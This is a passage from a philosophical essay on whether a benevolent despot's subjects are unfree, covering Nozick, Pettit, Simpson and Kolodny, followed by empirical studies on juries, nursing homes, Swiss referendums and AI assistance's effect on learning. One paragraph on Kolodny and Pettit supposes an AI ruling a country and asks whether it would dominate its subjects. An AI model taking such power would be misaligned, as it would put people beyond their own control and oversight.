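Robert Nozick, a libertarian colleague of Rawls at Harvard, doubted that having a say changes much. Nozick (1974), in *The Tale of the Slave*, tells a story in nine stages and asks the reader to imagine being the slave:

1. A brutal master beats you often and calls you out in the middle of the night, entirely as he pleases.
2. A kinder master beats you only for breaking his stated rules, such as missing your work quota, and gives you some free time.
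3. He has a group of slaves and divides things among them on decent grounds, considering their needs and merit.
4. He requires three days' work a week and leaves you the other four.
5. He lets you live and work where you like if you send him three-sevenths of your wages. He can change the fraction, call you back in an emergency, and forbid dangerous activities such as mountain climbing or smoking that threaten his income.
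6. He lets his other 10,000 slaves vote on all of this, including how much of your wages to take and what to forbid you. You have no vote.
7. You gain the right to join their discussions and try to persuade them.
8. They let you mark a ballot, and agree to open it if they split 5,000 to 5,000. This has never happened.
9. They count your ballot with theirs. It decides the issue if they are exactly tied, and otherwise makes no difference.

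Nozick then asks which step made it no longer the tale of a slave. He thinks that if the master gives up his power for good at the sixth stage, you have only gained a master with 10,000 heads. According to Essential Scholars (2023), the story follows a longer allegory in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* about the origins of a democratic state, which has the same moral, that having a say doesn't help an individual much if only the majority's decision carries weight.

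The story challenges anyone who condemns despotism as slavery but thinks elections cure it. The last step makes this view especially hard to defend. At the eighth stage, your ballot already breaks every tie that it would break at the ninth, so every vote has the same result at both stages. If each of the others voted by tossing a fair coin, they would tie about once in 125 votes. Each of them has the same chance of deciding an issue as you do, since each matters only when all the other votes, including yours, are evenly split. So you already have an equal share of power at the eighth stage, although it doesn't look that way.

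One answer to Nozick's question is that no single step has to end the slavery. Removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else, but a heap and a single grain are still different. This is correct and somewhat weakens the question, but it leaves open what distinguishes the last stage from the first, and whether the ninth is far enough along to no longer be slavery.

Another answer is that the 10,000 voters have too much power. They can take any share of your earnings and forbid you to smoke, and nothing protects your religion, your speech or your choice of work from them. Real democracies often have constitutions that protect these things. Nozick would welcome this answer, because he wanted strict limits on government whoever ran it. But a despot could observe the same limits, so they don't explain what is good about having a vote.

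Democrats do better to appeal to equality. At the first stage, one person commands and another obeys. At the ninth, all 10,001 of you are bound by the result and have the same share in making it. If you are a slave, then so is everyone else, and it is hard to say who the master is. Viehoff (2014) similarly argues in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that when everyone had an equal say in making a law, a person who disobeys it fails to respect their equality, because she puts her own judgement above everyone else's. A despot's decree can't bind people in this way, even if it is a better law.

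The appeal to equality works best when majorities change. Arneson describes mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland, where a stable Protestant majority could pass laws that subordinated Catholics. In his simplified version of the case, every Catholic can vote, speak and organise freely. A Catholic there could still correctly call the Protestant majority her master, and counting her vote with the rest wouldn't make her an equal.

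Nozick also leaves out how secure your vote is. He says that the 10,000 let you mark a ballot in appreciation of your useful contributions, so your vote seems to be a favour. If they could take it away when you annoyed them, you would have the same complaint as the citizens under Mill's lenient despot. The tale could go on for two more stages, after which it would be much harder to call you a slave. At the tenth, neither the old master nor the 10,000 can take away your equal vote. At the eleventh, they can't vote away your basic rights, and a permanent majority can't use the law to keep you subordinate.

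A good despot could take his people through the first five stages without giving up any power. He could even let them run elections on the terms of the later stages, provided he could cancel the result. But if he granted them the tenth stage over the country's main affairs, he would no longer be a despot.

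## Republican arguments that a kind master is still a master

Under Roman law, the answer to Nozick's question about when a slave stops being one was that he stops when his master frees him, however the master behaves before then. In Plautus's comedy *Mostellaria*, the slave Tranio spends three years doing much as he likes because his master is abroad and the master's son prefers drinking to giving orders. Tranio is still a slave throughout, and his master's return reminds him of it.

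The Romans called this relationship *dominatio*, from *dominus*, a master. A free person was someone over whom nobody had such power, and Pettit notes in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that the Romans equated being free with being a citizen. Writers who take up this idea of freedom are known as republicans, after the Roman republic. They have developed the status argument furthest, because they specify that the subjects of a kind ruler lack freedom.

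### Sidney and Price on gentle masters

Algernon Sidney argued in his *Discourses* that a man who serves the best and gentlest master in the world is as much a slave as one who serves the worst. The book appeared in 1698, fifteen years after the English crown beheaded Sidney for treason, and it answered Robert Filmer, who had claimed that no people can be freer than one ruled by a king. Sidney replied that liberty "solely consists in an independency upon the Will of another", so people who hold everything by a prince's grace are slaves. He joked that if Filmer was right, Magna Carta needed an extra clause saying it was in force only as long as it pleased the king.

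Richard Price, a Welsh minister, used the same idea to defend the American colonists. In *Observations on the Nature of Civil Liberty, the Principles of Government* (1776), he allowed that people may enjoy some liberty even under the most despotic government, but said that they owe it to the spirit of the times or to "an accidental mildness in the administration". In *Additional Observations on the Nature and Value of Civil Liberty* (1777), he wrote that individuals under the power of masters are not free "however equitably and kindly they may be treated", and that the same is true of communities. By Price's standard, Parliament's repeal of the hated stamp tax in 1766 mattered less to the colonists' liberty than its declaration that year that it could make laws for them in all cases whatsoever.

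But Price gave up this position when he considered a perfect ruler. If there were any men on whose wisdom and goodness we could absolutely depend, he wrote in 1777, "they could not possess too much power", and the love of liberty itself would make us run to them for direction. He thought God was such a ruler, whose government could not oppress anyone, so being subject to it was the same as complete freedom. He objected to human despots on the grounds that power intoxicates people and nobody is good enough to be trusted with it, which is the reliability argument.

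Price also had an objection that doesn't depend on how the ruler behaves. In the 1776 tract, he asked what could be more humiliating than having to look up from birth to "a creature no better than ourselves" as the master of our fortunes. Even a perfectly dependable king might be no better than his subjects in any way that entitled him to stand above them. Price didn't develop the point, but Niko Kolodny has recently built a theory on something close to it.

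### Paley and Berlin

William Paley, an English clergyman and early utilitarian, thought that writers like Price had confused liberty with the things that protect it. In *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785), he argued that people have civil liberty when the law restrains them only for the public good. He thought consenting to the laws was useful because it made pointless restrictions less likely. If a despot were as likely as an elected assembly to look after people's welfare, an absolute government could be "no less free than the purest democracy".

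Price argued that citizens are free only if their liberty is secure, which requires that no power exists that can take it away. He compared this to virtue, since we call people virtuous for the settled character that makes them act well, not only for their good acts. The comparison doesn't help him much against a good despot, because the despot's settled character is what makes his subjects safe.

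Paley also had a political reason for wanting to reject any definition that makes freedom depend on something "unattainable in experience". He thought it would raise people's expectations and disturb the public. A reviewer of Eric MacGilvray's *Liberal Freedom* (2022) suggests what those expectations were. If freedom means having no master, people may start asking questions about husbands and employers as well as kings. That may be a reason to fear the definition, but it doesn't show the definition is wrong.

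Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known statement of Paley's side in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1959). He wrote that a person is normally called free to the degree that nobody interferes with their activity. He separated the question of how much a government interferes with people from the question of who controls it, and concluded that liberty in this sense is compatible with some kinds of autocracy. He suggested that original minds and minorities may have suffered less persecution in Frederick II's Prussia or Joseph II's Austria than in many democracies. He allowed that self-government might protect liberty better on the whole, but saw no necessary connection between the two.

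Berlin compared options to doors and thought that freedom depends on how many are open, including the ones I don't want to go through. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to enjoy prison. Pettit accepts this and adds that even if all the doors are open, when a doorkeeper can shut any of them as he likes, I get through only because he lets me. Pettit also argues that if I can't free myself by changing my wishes, I can't do it by flattering the doorkeeper either.

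The two cases are not quite alike, because a prisoner who has learned to enjoy his cell is still locked in, while one who charms the guard walks out. Berlin could say that the second man has gained some liberty, even if he has to keep charming the guard. To disagree, Pettit needs to show that a door someone else can shut at will isn't fully open, a claim Paley denied.

### Pettit's definition of domination

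Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, say that a person is free in a choice to the extent that no one else has "the uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily" in it. Anyone who has that ability dominates her. Each part of the definition bears on the good despot:

- *No one else* covers individuals and organised groups, such as companies and states. A drought can stop a farmer from planting, or force her to beg from a landlord, but only the landlord can dominate her. A king, a junta or a ruling party can all be dominators.
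- *Ability* means having the power, whether or not the holder uses it. He must also know that he has it. A good despot who never uses his power still meets this condition.
- *To interfere voluntarily* is to choose to remove an option, attach a penalty to it, or deceive the person about it. Offering her a reward that she can refuse doesn't count. A despot who governed only by offering prizes wouldn't be interfering with anyone, but he could start issuing fines tomorrow.
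- *A choice* could be anything, but Pettit cares most about the basic liberties, which are important choices that everyone can make at the same time, such as speaking, worshipping, moving house or changing jobs. A ruler who makes all the laws can interfere in every one of these.
- *Uncontrolled* means that the holder doesn't have to use the power on terms set by the people it affects. A good despot sets his own terms.

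Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, uses the example of a drinks cabinet to illustrate control. To cut down on alcohol, I give you the key to the cabinet and make you promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When you refuse me a drink tonight, you interfere with my choice but don't dominate me, because you are following my instructions. If you kept the key only because you were worried about my health, you would dominate me. A good despot's concern for his subjects may likewise be sincere and well founded, but they have no control over it.

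Elected governments also tax, punish and forbid, so Pettit (2026) has to explain how a state can do this without dominating anyone. In *Domination and Subordination*, a paper he presented at New York University, he argues that citizens must together deprive the state of three powers. A constitutional right to leave stops it from keeping people in the country. Independent courts and general laws stop it from singling out individuals. Elections, and the freedom to challenge decisions in court, in the media and in the streets, stop it from imposing whatever uniform laws it likes. A good despot could open the borders and treat everyone alike, but his people couldn't hold him to either policy, and he would still decide alone what the laws should be.

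Pettit proposes a test for whether citizens have enough control. Suppose the government decides to build a prison near your house. You can accept the decision without resentment if you have good reason to think it was just tough luck, and not necessarily the work of officials who are hostile or indifferent to you. A good despot would fail this test even if nobody suspected him of hostility. Pettit wants the reassurance to come from a system that citizens control on equal terms, and under a despot it comes only from the despot's character. Frederick II's promise to act as if his people could call him to account would fail for the same reason.

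Pettit's test for relations between individuals is whether people can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. The result doesn't depend on how they actually feel, so a timid woman is free if the law protects her well, and a slave is unfree even if he is defiant. A good despot's subjects could pass this test with each other, because he can protect wives from husbands and workers from employers as well as any republic can.

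People pass Pettit's eyeball test if they can look others in the eye without fear or deference. He would expect a benevolent despot's subjects to fail it with the despot himself. Under an ordinary king they would, because a courtier who depends on the king's moods has good reason to watch every word. But if everyone knows that the ruler will never harm anybody and that flattery has no effect on him, his subjects have no reason to fear him or defer to him. A baker could safely tell him that his bread tax is stupid.

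Lovett and Pettit call this only a rough test of how well someone is protected against a power already known to exist, like looking for spots to see whether a child has recovered from measles. So they can still say that the ruler dominates the baker, as Mill could still call a lenient despot's subjects "legally slaves". But if the baker can look the ruler in the eye, the test no longer helps to explain what is bad about her position.

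### When the chance of harm is zero

A ruler who seems safe in any one year may still be dangerous over a lifetime. If he has a 1 per cent chance each year of turning on a particular subject, regardless of what happened in earlier years, the chance that he leaves her alone for fifty years is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 0.6. The chance that he turns on her at some point in those years is therefore about 40 per cent.

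Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two philosophers who defend a version of Berlin's view, measure a person's freedom partly by how likely other people are to prevent her from acting. They can explain this subject's loss without mentioning masters. If she owns a shop, she has a 40 per cent chance of losing it to the ruler. If she flatters him to reduce the risk, she is no longer free both to keep the shop and to say what she thinks of him. Their explanation covers most of what republicans dislike about living under an ordinary kind master.

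If the ruler's yearly chance of turning on the shopkeeper is zero, the chance over fifty years is also zero, so on Carter's and Kramer's accounts his power does not make her less free. Simpson describes Kramer's example of a gentle giant who could overpower everyone but lives alone, foraging and meditating. Kramer says the giant dominates his neighbours without making them any less free. For Pettit, the shopkeeper is still unfree because she is as much under the ruler's power as before.

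We can state the disagreement more exactly by splitting the risk in two. Let *p* be the chance that a ruler wants to interfere with the shopkeeper in a given year, and *q* the chance that he succeeds if he tries. The chance that he interferes is *p* × *q*. Carter and Kramer look at the product, while Lovett and Pettit want *q* to be as low as possible whatever *p* is. Compare two governments:

| | Wants to interfere (*p*) | Succeeds if it tries (*q*) | Interferes in a year | Interferes within 50 years |
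|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | about 22% |
| Good despot | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% | about 5% |

Other things being equal, Carter and Kramer should say she is freer under the despot. Pettit should say she is freer under the elected government, because courts and voters usually stop that government, while nothing stops the despot.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit argues that a subject has two separate grounds for concern. The first is that someone may interfere with her, which is more worrying the more likely it is. The second is that she is under someone's power, which remains a concern however unlikely that person is to use it. Pettit adds that a person who learns only afterwards that she was in another's power will see that she wasn't fully free at the time.

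The usual evidence for the second ground is our reaction to kind slave owners. But real owners died, went bankrupt or changed their minds, and their slaves could end up with someone worse, so our reaction may come partly from that risk. A better example would leave risk out. Suppose you discover that for ten years your neighbour had a legal right to enter your house whenever he liked. He never did, and you are now certain that he never would have. Many people would still object to the arrangement, though not because of any danger. The example supports Pettit, though someone who feels no objection isn't obviously mistaken.

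Pettit also cares why the chance is zero. According to Simpson, Pettit accepts that an obstacle inside a person's own mind can count as a check, but only if it disables him, as a phobia does. So a ruler who could take the shop but never will is a dominator, while one who is mentally unable to sign the order may not be. It is hard to say which describes a perfectly good man, since some people who say they couldn't hit a child mean it literally.

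### Could any large group be a master?

Simpson argues that if unused power makes people unfree, then nobody can ever be free. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom can coerce him together, though none can do it alone. If one master is looking for a partner, the slave plainly depends on the goodwill of the other two. If all three are kind, Simpson thinks the slave still depends on their goodwill, since any two could change their minds. Pettit can't reply that they are too decent to coerce him, because he doesn't count decency as a check on power.

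Simpson also gives a more realistic case. A Dalit, a member of the castes that others in India once treated as untouchable, draws water from a well that higher castes use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off one attacker but not two. An angry Brahmin is looking for someone to help him attack. Suppose that everyone in the village then comes to reject the caste system, and the man draws his water without a thought. Only his neighbours' convictions have changed, so the view that convictions don't count implies, implausibly, that he is no freer than before.

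Pettit can't simply deny that scattered individuals have power together, because he relies on it himself. In his theory, the state is ultimately prevented from dominating its citizens because they could unite to resist it. If people have this power before they unite, any large enough group has power over any individual. If they don't, nothing controls the state. Simpson concludes that people are unfree either way.

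Lovett and Pettit reply that people who might unite have a joint power only if, when they wanted to act together, they would know this about each other and see a way to do it. For example, a woman runs through a park every evening, and any two of her neighbours could overpower her. But two neighbours who wanted to would not know about each other, would have no plan, and would take a serious risk by asking around, so they don't dominate her. The white customers of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century did dominate a Black customer, even on days when nobody said anything, because they all knew that if one of them told him to leave, the others would back up the one who spoke.

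Lovett and Pettit think that citizens of a healthy democracy are ready to act against a government that breaks the constitution, because each expects others to join a protest. They think these same citizens are not ready to gang up on a random person and would disapprove of anyone who suggested it.

Their reply also applies to the possible defence that subjects already control a despot because he would fall if they all stopped obeying him. In 2026 Pettit called this a fallacy and traced it to Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French writer. Each subject would need good reason to expect the others to stop too, and under a despot nobody has arranged for them to have one.

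Kolodny, who shares Simpson's doubts, objects that people who can restrain a government can also stop restraining it and let it persecute someone on their behalf. Pettit answers that this doesn't follow. He compares these people to drivers, who together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no joint plan for abandoning those rules.

This answer is weaker when people don't need to coordinate. In 1942 the United States government began forcing about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, into camps. Other Americans could let this happen without coordinating, because each of them only had to do nothing. Pettit could reply that it was the state that dominated these people, because they had never had an equal share in controlling it. That would save his theory, but it would mean that real democracies have often dominated their minorities.

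Simpson concludes that we have to count people as free even when they depend on the virtue of others. If he is right, a despot's virtue might leave his subjects free, just as the villagers' convictions leave the man at the well free. One king is more likely to turn bad than a whole village, but this difference in probability disappears if the king is certain to stay good. So Pettit's theory works against a perfect despot only if Lovett and Pettit's reply succeeds.

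### Kolodny on being beneath someone

Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks republicans have noticed a real wrong but misdescribed it. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that each of us has a claim against standing in a "relation of inferiority" to another person, with slavery and caste as the extreme cases. As Pettit explains the theory, someone can be inferior to another person by being under that person's power, having less power over others, or getting less respect for no good reason.

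Kolodny adds that a difference in power makes one person inferior only if it shows up in how the two relate to each other. This happens when the stronger person uses the power or welcomes having it, or when the weaker person submits to it, perhaps by feeling grateful that the stronger one doesn't use it. He also thinks the inequality matters less if it is brief, limited or easy to escape. A driving examiner, for example, has power over a learner for only forty minutes and only over whether she gets a licence, and she never has to see him again.

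Unlike the examiner's power, a good despot's power lasts for years, covers nearly everything, and is hard to escape. He also uses it every day, since governing consists of using it. Kolodny can therefore object that the shopkeeper is beneath the despot now, even if she is certain to keep her shop. This objection does not depend on what the despot might do in future, which gives it an advantage over Pettit's when the chance of harm is zero.

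Kolodny has to explain how any state avoids the same objection, since behind the robes and badges its decisions are those of "other people". His answer is that officials need not stand above citizens if several conditions hold:

- Impersonal reasons justify their power, and they use it only for such reasons.
- The laws they make apply to them too.
- They answer to the citizens, and the citizens don't answer to them in the same way.
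- Every citizen has an equal opportunity to influence what they decide.

When the last condition holds, nobody can complain of being subordinate to another person because the other has more influence. A conscientious despot could satisfy the first two conditions by himself, but he can't satisfy the rest and remain a despot. However, Kolodny leaves open whether equal influence is always necessary, so his theory may not condemn a very conscientious despot as firmly as it first appears to.

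Pettit replies that words like "master" and "despot" describe people who have power over others. Their higher rank usually follows from that power, and a slave's main complaint is about the power. He also rejects Kolodny's charge that republicans worry about mere possibilities. A stranger gaining power over me one day is a mere possibility, but an employer who can ruin me already has that power.

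Pettit's main criticism is that Kolodny makes the wrong depend too much on people's attitudes. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Suppose Torvald were full of goodwill and even regretted having this power. Pettit argues that, on Kolodny's account, this would solve Nora's problem, although the law would still give her husband power over her. On that account, Nora could also solve the problem herself by becoming defiant, which implies that she is partly to blame if she doesn't.

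This criticism is more convincing about husbands than about rulers. Torvald might never use his legal power, in which case it might play no part in the marriage. A despot can dislike his position and forbid anyone to bow to him, but he still has to decide how much tax the shopkeeper pays. He could try to meet Kolodny's conditions voluntarily, though. Pettit complains that Kolodny doesn't make clear whether it is enough for officials to choose to meet these conditions or whether citizens must be able to force officials to meet them.

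Kolodny limits his claim to relations between natural persons. He thinks it is a kind of category mistake to say that someone ranks below a collective body such as a state. On this view, if one person ruled by commanding an obedient AI, everyone else would be beneath that person. If the AI itself ruled, its subjects might all be equals, with no human being above them, and Kolodny's main objection would not apply. He allows that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in itself, but he finds this less obvious than the wrong of being beneath another person.

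Pettit's theory has no such limit. He counts as an agent any system that can reliably achieve its goals in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. An AI capable of governing a country would meet that description, so on his account it would dominate its subjects as a king would. Robert Sparrow accepts this conclusion for friendly AI, while Morgan Luck thinks such domination might not be so bad.

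## Evidence on whether having a say develops people

Mill's argument that a good despot makes people passive rests on three claims that researchers can test separately:

- Taking part in public decisions builds knowledge and public spirit.
- Having control over one's life improves well-being or effort, apart from any better results it brings.
- People who have things decided for them lose ability, or never gain it.

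Nobody has tested these claims under a good despot. The evidence comes from studies of jurors, students, nursing-home residents and people who use AI, and it is stronger for some claims than others.

### Jury service

Juries are a good test of the first claim because courts summon jurors, so they differ less from other citizens than volunteers do. In *Jury Service and Electoral Participation*, Gastil, Deess and colleagues (2008) found voting records for 8,614 of 13,237 jurors from eight American counties. They compared jurors who had deliberated with jurors whose trials ended before they could, for instance because the two sides settled.

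Deliberating clearly affected later voting in only one of the study's four groups, people who had voted in fewer than half of earlier elections and then served on a criminal jury. After the trial, those whose jury reached a verdict voted about 4 percentage points more often than the comparison jurors, and those whose jury couldn't agree voted about 7 points more often. Turnout also rose by about 1.3 points for each extra charge the jury had to consider. Alternates, who sat through the trial but didn't deliberate, showed no significant change. This pattern suggests that people learn from deciding and not just from watching, as Mill would have expected.

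The 4-point result is statistically weak, since it is significant only at the 10 per cent level. If jury service had no effect, a test at that level would still give a false positive one time in ten, and tests on four independent groups would give at least one about 34 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). But the researchers had predicted which group would respond, and *Civic Awakening in the Jury Room* (Gastil, Deess and Weiser, 2002) had already found a similar effect in one county in Washington State. Another limitation is that the trials didn't collapse at random, so the comparison is only close to an experiment.

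The evidence from civil juries is harder to explain on Mill's view. Civil jurors also weigh other people's interests, but *Deliberative Democracy and the American Civil Jury* (Hans, Gastil and Feller 2014) reports no overall increase in civic engagement after civil trials. Voting more often also isn't the same as becoming wiser or fairer. In other research by Gastil's group, summarised in Democratic Audit's *People who serve on juries are more likely to involve themselves*, former jurors reported following the news more closely and talking more with neighbours about local issues. These are self-reports, from people who may feel that jury service ought to have improved them.

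An experiment in Sierra Leone came closer to Mill's idea of people running their own affairs. *Reshaping Institutions* (2012), by Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel, studied 236 villages. A programme gave a random half of them grants and helped the villagers decide together how to spend the money, with guaranteed roles for women and young people. These villages got better public facilities. But when the researchers later gave all the villages new opportunities to organise, those that had taken part in the programme were no better than the others at acting together or including women and young people. The programme may have been too weak to change old habits, since it lasted only a few years and worked alongside powerful chiefs, but it was still a direct test of whether villagers learn self-government by practising it.

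### Voting and partisanship

Loewen, Milner and Hicks (2008), in *Does Compulsory Voting Lead to More Informed and Engaged Citizens?*, tested whether people learn more about politics if they have to vote. They recruited college students in Quebec who could vote for the first time in the 2007 provincial election, and offered each $25. Half the students, chosen at random, only had to complete two surveys to get the money, while the others also had to vote. The Wilson Quarterly (2009) reports that the two groups did equally well on the tests of political knowledge and discussed politics equally often, though there was slight evidence that those who had to vote followed the news more closely.

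The experiment was small and covered a single campaign, and losing $25 is not much like breaking a law. The students could also earn the money by voting without learning anything. Comparisons between countries give mixed results. *Enforced compulsory voting results in more evenly distributed political knowledge* (Sheppard, 2015) found that citizens were better informed in countries that enforce compulsory voting, but those countries differ from others in many ways. A later study by Dieter Stiers and colleagues found no increase in engagement, according to PsyPost's *Forcing people to vote doesn't make them more engaged citizens, study finds*.

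Some political activity may even make people less fair-minded. In *Hearing the Other Side* (2006), the political scientist Diana Mutz used surveys to compare Americans who discussed politics with opponents with those who mostly discussed it with allies. The first group knew more about the reasons for opposing views and were more tolerant, but were less likely to take part in politics. The most active citizens tended to talk to people who agreed with them. Jason Brennan, the defender of epistocracy, uses findings like these to argue that participation turns indifferent people into partisan "hooligans". Mutz's surveys can't show this, because people who are already partisan may be more likely to become active. But her findings count against the idea that every kind of political activity teaches people to consider the other side.

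A jury, unlike a party meeting, brings together strangers who disagree and often keeps them talking until they reach a decision. So if Mill is right about public spirit, people probably learn it in bodies like juries and town councils.

### Control in nursing homes

The best-known evidence that control is good for people comes from a Connecticut nursing home. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin describe how the administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves, let them choose which night to watch a film, and gave them each a plant to look after. On another floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents, and nurses watered the plants. After three weeks, combined ratings had improved for 93 per cent of the residents given more responsibility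 and 21 per cent of the others.

The experiment had only one floor in each condition, so a kinder nurse or a livelier group of friends on one floor could have produced the same difference. The World Database of Happiness entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* lists only 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51 per cent.

Eighteen months later, 15 per cent of the residents with more responsibility had died, against 30 per cent of the others, according to the consultancy SUE Behavioural Design. The groups were small, with 7 deaths among 47 people and 13 among 44. If responsibility made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9 per cent of the time. Langer and Rodin later corrected an error in their calculation and called the result "only marginally significant", according to *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* in McKnight's.

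Richard Schulz ran a similar experiment in the 1970s with about forty residents of a retirement home. Some residents chose when students visited them and for how long. Others had no choice but knew in advance when a visitor would come, a third group got unannounced visits, and a fourth got none. The first two groups both did better than the last two. This suggests that much of the benefit came from predictability, which a reliable despot could provide.

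Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed the residents for up to three and a half years after the visits ended. In 1978 they reported that the two groups that had benefited had declined steeply, while the other two had stayed about the same. The sample was tiny, and the residents had lost their visitors as well as their control. But if the result is sound, giving people control and then taking it away may leave them worse off than never giving it.

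Both experiments are relevant to Mill's lenient despot. The nursing-home residents had their new choices only because the administrator allowed it, and they seemed to benefit anyway. But neither experiment compared its participants with people whose control nobody could take away.

### Having a say in the rules

Some Swiss cantons make it much easier than others for citizens to force a referendum. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (2000), Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer scored each canton from 1 to 6 for direct democracy and compared the scores with how satisfied about 6,000 residents said they were with their lives. Each extra point was associated with a rise of about 2.8 percentage points in the share who were very satisfied. Foreigners, who live under the same cantonal laws but mostly can't vote on them, showed a smaller gain. Frey and Stutzer concluded that people value the right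 to take part as well as the policies it produces.

Cantons also differ in language and culture, so direct democracy may not be what makes people in some cantons happier. In 2008, David Dorn and colleagues used newer Swiss data and found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction. Even if the link is real, it shows at most that more democracy makes people happier than less, because all these cantons are democracies.

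In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman tested whether a rule affects people differently when they have chosen it themselves. Students played a game in which each player earns more by cheating a partner, but both earn more if they cooperate than if both cheat. Partway through, they voted on whether to introduce a fine for cheating. A computer then decided at random whether to count a group's votes or to ignore them and pick the rule itself. This let the researchers compare students who had chosen the fine with students who had voted the same way but had it imposed on them. They estimated that the fine's effect on cooperation was about 40 per cent larger when the students had chosen it.

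This is good evidence that choosing a rule can affect behaviour apart from the rule's content. But the stakes were small, the session was short, and players also learn something about one another from the result of a vote. If I learn that most of my group voted to punish cheating, I have more reason to expect them to cooperate. A despot could give his people some of the same information by publishing an honest poll.

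Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz measured how much people would pay to make a decision themselves. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), students in Zurich could either choose a project themselves or let a partner choose it. The students then valued each option's chances of winning money as a lottery, with no decision attached. They had kept the decision even when letting the partner choose would have brought them a better lottery, giving up about 17 per cent of the lottery's value on average.

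Keeping the decision also gave a student power over the partner's pay, and rulers may enjoy that kind of power too. A later experiment by Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel separated these motives and found that people valued decision rights mainly because they disliked someone else interfering in their outcomes, and less because they enjoyed choosing or having power. This dislike is close to the feeling behind the status argument. But if people put a monetary value on avoiding interference, that implies they would accept it for a large enough gain. These experiments also show only what people prefer, not what they are entitled to.

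### Skill and effort after using AI

AI assistants have made the third claim much easier to test, because people can now hand over work they once had to think through themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes the quality of what people produce with AI from what they can do without it. The quality of their work often improves while their unaided ability stays the same or falls, so a fair test has to be done without AI.

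*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Participants solved a series of problems, and some had an AI assistant that would give the answer on request. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. They could skip any problem without losing money.

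| Experiment | People analysed | Correct: AI group | Correct: no AI | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The improved fractions experiment is the most reliable. In the first one, the researchers excluded people who couldn't solve three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this test by copying answers. In the improved experiment, the researchers fixed this by testing participants before giving them the AI. The difference in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

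People don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, so the experiments are better evidence of missed practice and less effort afterwards than of lost skill. Irritation at losing the assistant may also explain part of the drop. In the improved experiment, people who had mainly asked the AI for answers got 65 per cent right on their own, compared with 76 per cent for people who had asked for hints. But participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between the groups may explain the gap.

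Other randomised experiments tested people who were learning something new. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students, which Fan describes, access to a standard chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered later exam scores by 17 per cent. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and did not detectably lower exam scores. In a trial by Shen and Tamkin, which *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes, 52 software developers learned with or without AI, and those who had it scored 17 per cent lower on a later test taken without it. Both trials measured how well people learned particular material, not their general ability to think.

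The students with the standard chatbot in Bastani's trial thought they had learned as much as everyone else, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. This matters for judging a despotism, because people who don't notice that they are learning less will not complain about it, so their contentment would be poor evidence that they had lost nothing.

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), the largest study, covered a much longer period, using 30 months of school records for 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county. It compared changes in pupils' marks after they started using AI with changes among pupils who never used it. Homework scores rose by 18 per cent, but scores in monthly exams without AI fell by 20 per cent within six months. The full effect on entrance exams took about two years to appear. About four-fifths of the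 users finished their homework suspiciously fast, and these pupils accounted for most of the loss. Users who spent as long on homework as other pupils lost little.

The pupils weren't assigned AI at random, and they themselves reported when they had started using it. A pupil who is losing interest in school may turn to AI for that reason, and his marks would have fallen anyway. Data from an American mathematics platform provide a check on this. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports that after ChatGPT appeared, the share of word problems that the platform's students solved correctly in supervised tests fell from about 80 to 60 per cent. Their results did not decline on graphing problems, which AI was less able to solve for them.

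AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students with access to ordinary AI tools scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others on a test immediately afterwards, and 5.1 points higher a week later. Neither test allowed AI. Those students had spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. The first test had only five questions, so the average gain was about a third of a question. But this was a randomised trial with unrestricted AI, and it found the opposite of what Mill would predict. Many of the students had used the AI to explain things, so they still had plenty of thinking to do themselves.

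### Losing a skill one already has

Most of these studies are about whether learners gain an ability. A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, is a better test of whether experts lose one. It covered 19 experienced doctors who look for growths in the bowel. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths, the doctors found precancerous ones in 28.4 per cent of their examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. The study wasn't randomised, and the patients may have differed between the two periods.

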